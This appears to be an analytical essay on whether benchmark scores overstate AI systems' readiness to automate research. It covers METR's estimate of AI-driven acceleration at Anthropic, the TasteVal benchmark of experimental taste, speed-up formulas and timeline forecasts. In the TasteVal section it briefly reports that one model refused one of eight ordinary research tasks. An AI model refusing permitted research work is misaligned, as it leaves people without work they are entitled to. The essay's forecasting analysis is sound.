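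Pattern retrieval could make test scores a poor basis for forecasting automated research. Test makers need problems with known answers and clear marking rules, and such problems tend to resemble ones that people have already solved. A test may therefore contain more familiar work than research does. If so, and if the system is much better at familiar work, its score will overstate its ability to do research.

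Suppose 90% of the problems in a test resemble cases in the training data, but only 60% of research tasks do. The table compares four imaginary systems.

| System | Familiar tasks solved | Unfamiliar tasks solved | Test score | Success across research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system that retrieves | 50% | 20% | 47% | 38% |
| Newer system that retrieves | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 65% |
| Perfect system that retrieves | 100% | 20% | 92% | 68% |
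| System that derives its answers | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The newer retrieving system and the deriving system have the same test score, but the retrieving system fails at a third of research tasks and the deriving system at an eighth. The third premise also fails, because a forecaster who saw the test score rise from 47% to 87.5% in one generation would expect research success to keep climbing, but it can rise by only three more points.

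### Why retrieval might be enough

A forecaster who expects rapid automation can accept that AI systems rely heavily on retrieval, because a lot of research is familiar work. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 out of 50 unpublished physics problems, and even these mostly extended known results with known techniques.

Developers can also make an unfamiliar regime familiar by training on it. FourCastNet, for example, forecast the strongest storms much better once its training data included strong storms from another ocean. This is easiest where a program can check answers, because reinforcement learning then needs no human solutions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the result takes a long time to check. Deciding what to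 research next is one such task.

A system that can run experiments may not need to extrapolate. If it has only a table of pendulum periods for swings up to 30 degrees, it can release a pendulum at 90 degrees and time it. How practical this is depends on the field. Many experiments in AI research are programs that finish within hours, but experiments in a chemistry or biology laboratory require manual work and materials. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that scientists already use AI a great deal, but that it helps them less in the lab.

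This argument is strong for AI research and weaker for laboratory science. It would be more convincing if companies that use AI heavily in their own research had become faster.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that the team is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the increase.

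Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's estimate, which relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

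This is better evidence than a benchmark score alone, because it concerns the pace of a real company's research, including work that no benchmark covers. If AI helped only with textbook exercises, Anthropic wouldn't have sped up. However, METR measured that pace with benchmarks, mostly of tasks with clear answers. Developers can train on such tasks most easily, so the tasks probably resemble the training data. The index would rise in much the same way if AI had sped up only the research that improves performance on such tasks.

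Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

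METR has also tested models on tasks without clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's summary, models can complete increasingly long tasks but are weaker where a task calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

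The models' training data must contain plenty of philosophy, so these failures don't show that the models were far from their training data. A task can be familiar and still be hard to mark. Tasks that are hard to mark do tend to be less familiar, because developers train most heavily on tasks that a program can mark. But a forecaster should treat the two problems separately, because more training data might fix unfamiliarity, while marking will stay hard until somebody finds a reliable way to tell good work from bad.

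### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The evidence from Google DeepMind is thinner and mixed. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch, the documentation for the company's Gemini 4 Argon model lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch judged that the company was still well short of the levels that would trigger an alert, but put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

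However, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true, since AI systems could help researchers a good deal with coding and debugging and still fall short of the company's thresholds. The situation may also have changed by late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. Neither account includes a figure for how much faster DeepMind's research has become, so neither can confirm or contradict the acceleration at Anthropic.

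Neither account shows how DeepMind's systems handle unfamiliar work. A system could miss a threshold because it fails on unfamiliar problems or because it is unreliable on long routine ones. Help with routine coding alone could bring forward the next release.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests "experimental taste", which most benchmarks leave out. This is the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

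The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret but published a similar one that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine as well as possible.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours of computation to match a result that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts'. It refused one of the eight tasks and attempted the other seven.

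Jaffe and Sherburn wanted tasks with no solution online, where a solution to a similar problem wouldn't transfer directly. This rules out the crudest retrieval. But topics such as the selection of training text have a large literature, and the models could search the web. To see how far the models moved beyond that literature, the researchers had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, search for precedents for 540 final submissions and sort them into four classes:

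| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe with adjusted settings |
| Composed | A new combination of published parts |
| Modified | At least one published part with a changed structure |
| Invented | At least one structural part that doesn't exist in the literature |

None of the submissions counted as Invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. Submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were mostly Tuned, and those from more efficient runs were mostly Composed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress so far has come from shallow and moderate optimisation rather than novel ideas, and that it may slow if further gains need deeper ideas.

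The human results complicate that conclusion, because the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. This supports the view that much research is familiar work, at least for projects of this length. But TasteVal therefore can't show whether models would fall behind people on a problem that requires invention.

In the standard tasks, the model can see how well each attempt does on a validation set. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this score on four tasks and retested two models. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about 9.5 times as efficient without it, so the progress between them didn't depend on having a score to optimise.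 This result is more encouraging than the drops for forecasters who expect rapid automation.

Some weaknesses remain. The best human runs began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Models are also only moderately good at predicting experimental results. On 1,173 past experiments, they closed about half the gap between assuming the last score would repeat and the best possible prediction. They evidently still learn much by trial and error, which works well when a trial takes an hour.

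### How unfamiliar work limits the speed-up

A company can have a system that does most of its research tasks very quickly and still speed up only modestly. If p is the share of research time that goes on tasks the system can do, and s is how many times faster it does them, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and a system works 20 times as fast as they do. If the system can do 90 days' worth of the work, it finishes that part in 4.5 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 14.5 days, a speed-up of 6.9 times. If the system can do only 60 days' worth, the project takes 3 + 40 = 43 days, a speed-up of 2.3 times.

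| Share of work the system can do | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 100 |

When p is 0.6, making the system faster hardly helps. Doubling s from 20 to 40 raises the speed-up from 2.3 to 2.4, while keeping s at 20 and raising p to 0.7 raises it to 3.0.

For a system that mainly retrieves, p is roughly the share of research time spent in familiar regimes. A benchmark of familiar problems measures how well the system performs within that share, not how large the share is. Unfamiliar work can also reduce the gain on familiar work if nobody can tell in advance which results to trust. Suppose people must check everything the system does, and each check takes a tenth of the time the task used to take. With p = 0.9 and s = 20, the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 4.3.

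But p can change. It rises when developers train on a new kind of task, when a system can replace a doubtful extrapolation with a cheap experiment, and when a newer system can derive what an older one had to look up. Researchers can also raise it by reorganising their projects around the work AI does well. Familiar problems get solved first, though, which may lower p by leaving stranger ones.

The formula is also stricter than real research, because it assumes that research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, shows this with a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and had to stay in proportion to their other work, their code output could at most have doubled. They must therefore have found uses for extra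 code without a matching increase in other work. A standard economic formula that allows for this gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8, for each researcher. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code than people would, or code that is barely useful.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and computing power is unlimited, research effort can grow by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The last column of the table shows this limit for σ = 0. The paper's calibration uses σ = 0.61, which raises the limit from 2.5 to about 10 for α = 0.6, and from 10 to about 370 for α = 0.9. Easier substitution therefore makes large speed-ups more plausible, but also makes the forecast depend even more on the share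 of tasks AI can do.

### What forecasting models assume

Few forecasting models mention retrieval, but several contain an assumption that has the same effect. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, has a parameter for how fast AI systems gain research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced its value with their own estimate, the median date for AI that far surpasses people moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that gains in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. To get these results, they had to assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the part they did.

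*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, LessWrong, 2026) questions that assumption and modifies the AI Futures Model by splitting research taste into two skills. "Transfer" is finding small-scale improvements that survive at large scale, which a system can practise because it eventually sees the results. "Validity" is choosing measurements that reflect what people want, which is much harder to check. In the modified model, if both skills improve by 3 standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress, AI outperforms top human experts in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5, the date is February 2029. This 20-month delay is surprisingly small given that validity improves at a sixth of the rate, though the 0.5 is assumed rather than measured.

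*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. This depends on how much each gain in AI capability increases research effort, for which the paper acknowledges there is almost no evidence. It puts the threshold at about 15% more research effort per ECI point, and a rough calculation suggests that the actual figure is lower. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better experimental taste could make up the difference, since it makes each hour of experimental computing about 15% more valuable per point. But this requires AI to direct all the experiments, so the result again depends on how much work AI can't yet take over. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable estimates, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

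METR's assessment has led some forecasters to expect automated research much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that a company will probably have AI researchers more useful than the world's best human team in 2027. Before the assessment, the group's earliest forecast was a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update is reasonable if the acceleration on well-specified tasks also applies to the rest of research, but METR's data don't establish that it does.

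### Trend lines extrapolate too

A forecast that continues a trend is itself a prediction outside the range of the data, because it assumes that a curve fitted to past scores will still hold at levels of capability nobody has observed. The same cautions apply to it as to a neural network that extrapolates in a straight line beyond its training data.

As a precaution, a forecaster can test the curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of capability, comparing several curves by how well they predict the held-out points. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, which it attributes to reasoning models. Such a test helps a forecaster choose between curves over a short range, but it can't guarantee that the chosen curve will hold over a long one. The curve through the pendulum periods,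 for example, was good at 90 degrees and poor at 170.

TasteVal illustrates how fast the uncertainty grows. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Over the nine months after December 2025, the earlier trend would give a 1.6-fold gain and the later trend an eightfold gain. Another year at the new rate would raise the best multiplier from 2.3 to about 37. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a range from 12 to about 300, and a return to the old rate would give 4. At 37, a model would match the best expert's 40-hour result in about 65 minutes. Some of the training runs may take longer than that, a limit the extrapolation doesn't account for.

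The choice of measure also matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of final results instead of the computation needed to match the expert, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout and no significant acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching the expert's level, but their progress beyond it has not sped up in the same way. This would be expected if they were mastering familiar methods, but it could also happen because each further improvement on these tasks is harder to get.

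Forecasting is also harder when the end point is undefined. The AI Futures Project used to forecast the automation of coding from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. The horizon also varies with the kind of task and the reliability required. For easily checked software tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated a horizon of between a month and several years at 50% reliability, as of March 2026, and a much shorter one at 90%.

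None of this makes a slowdown more likely than continued acceleration. Extrapolations can be too high or too low, and recently the cautious forecasts have been less accurate. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate.

### What to ask of a test

To judge whether a score will carry over to research, a forecaster should first ask how much the test's problems differ from the training data. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can measure this exactly, but evaluators can approximate it by checking whether models recall the published answer, searching for precedents as Jaffe and Sherburn did, or using problems that appeared after the training cut-off.

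Testing models at a single distance from familiar problems isn't enough, because a low score on unfamiliar problems might only mean that they are hard. It is more informative to sort problems of similar difficulty by distance and measure how steeply accuracy falls as distance increases. Forecasters can then check whether this slope changes from one generation of models to the next. Two successors to an old model could have the same average score but different slopes.

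| Problems | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problems | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| The same problems with new numbers | 80% | 97% | 83% |
| A changed condition that defeats the usual method | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| An unfamiliar law | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 70% |

A trend line through the averages would be the same in both cases. But on research split equally between the last two kinds of problem, success would rise from 35% to 42% with model A and to 53% with model B. As with the weather records, evaluators should choose the problems before they see any scores.

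Few existing tests report a slope, but some provide indirect evidence about it. In the altered-law benchmark of Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 did almost as well when no model could recall the published formula, so its accuracy hardly depended on having seen the formula before. In TasteVal, at most 1 in 30 of each model's submissions changed the structure of a published method until GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so more often. Both results suggest that newer models are getting better at unfamiliar work as well as familiar work, though neither covers the choice of which problems to study.

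Whether models reason from laws or retrieve patterns affects which forecasts make sense. If accuracy on distant problems rises along with accuracy on familiar ones, then p can grow with each new model, and forecasts of rapid automation become much more credible. If accuracy improves only on familiar problems, automation can still spread, but only as fast as developers can collect training data or find ways to check answers for each new kind of work.
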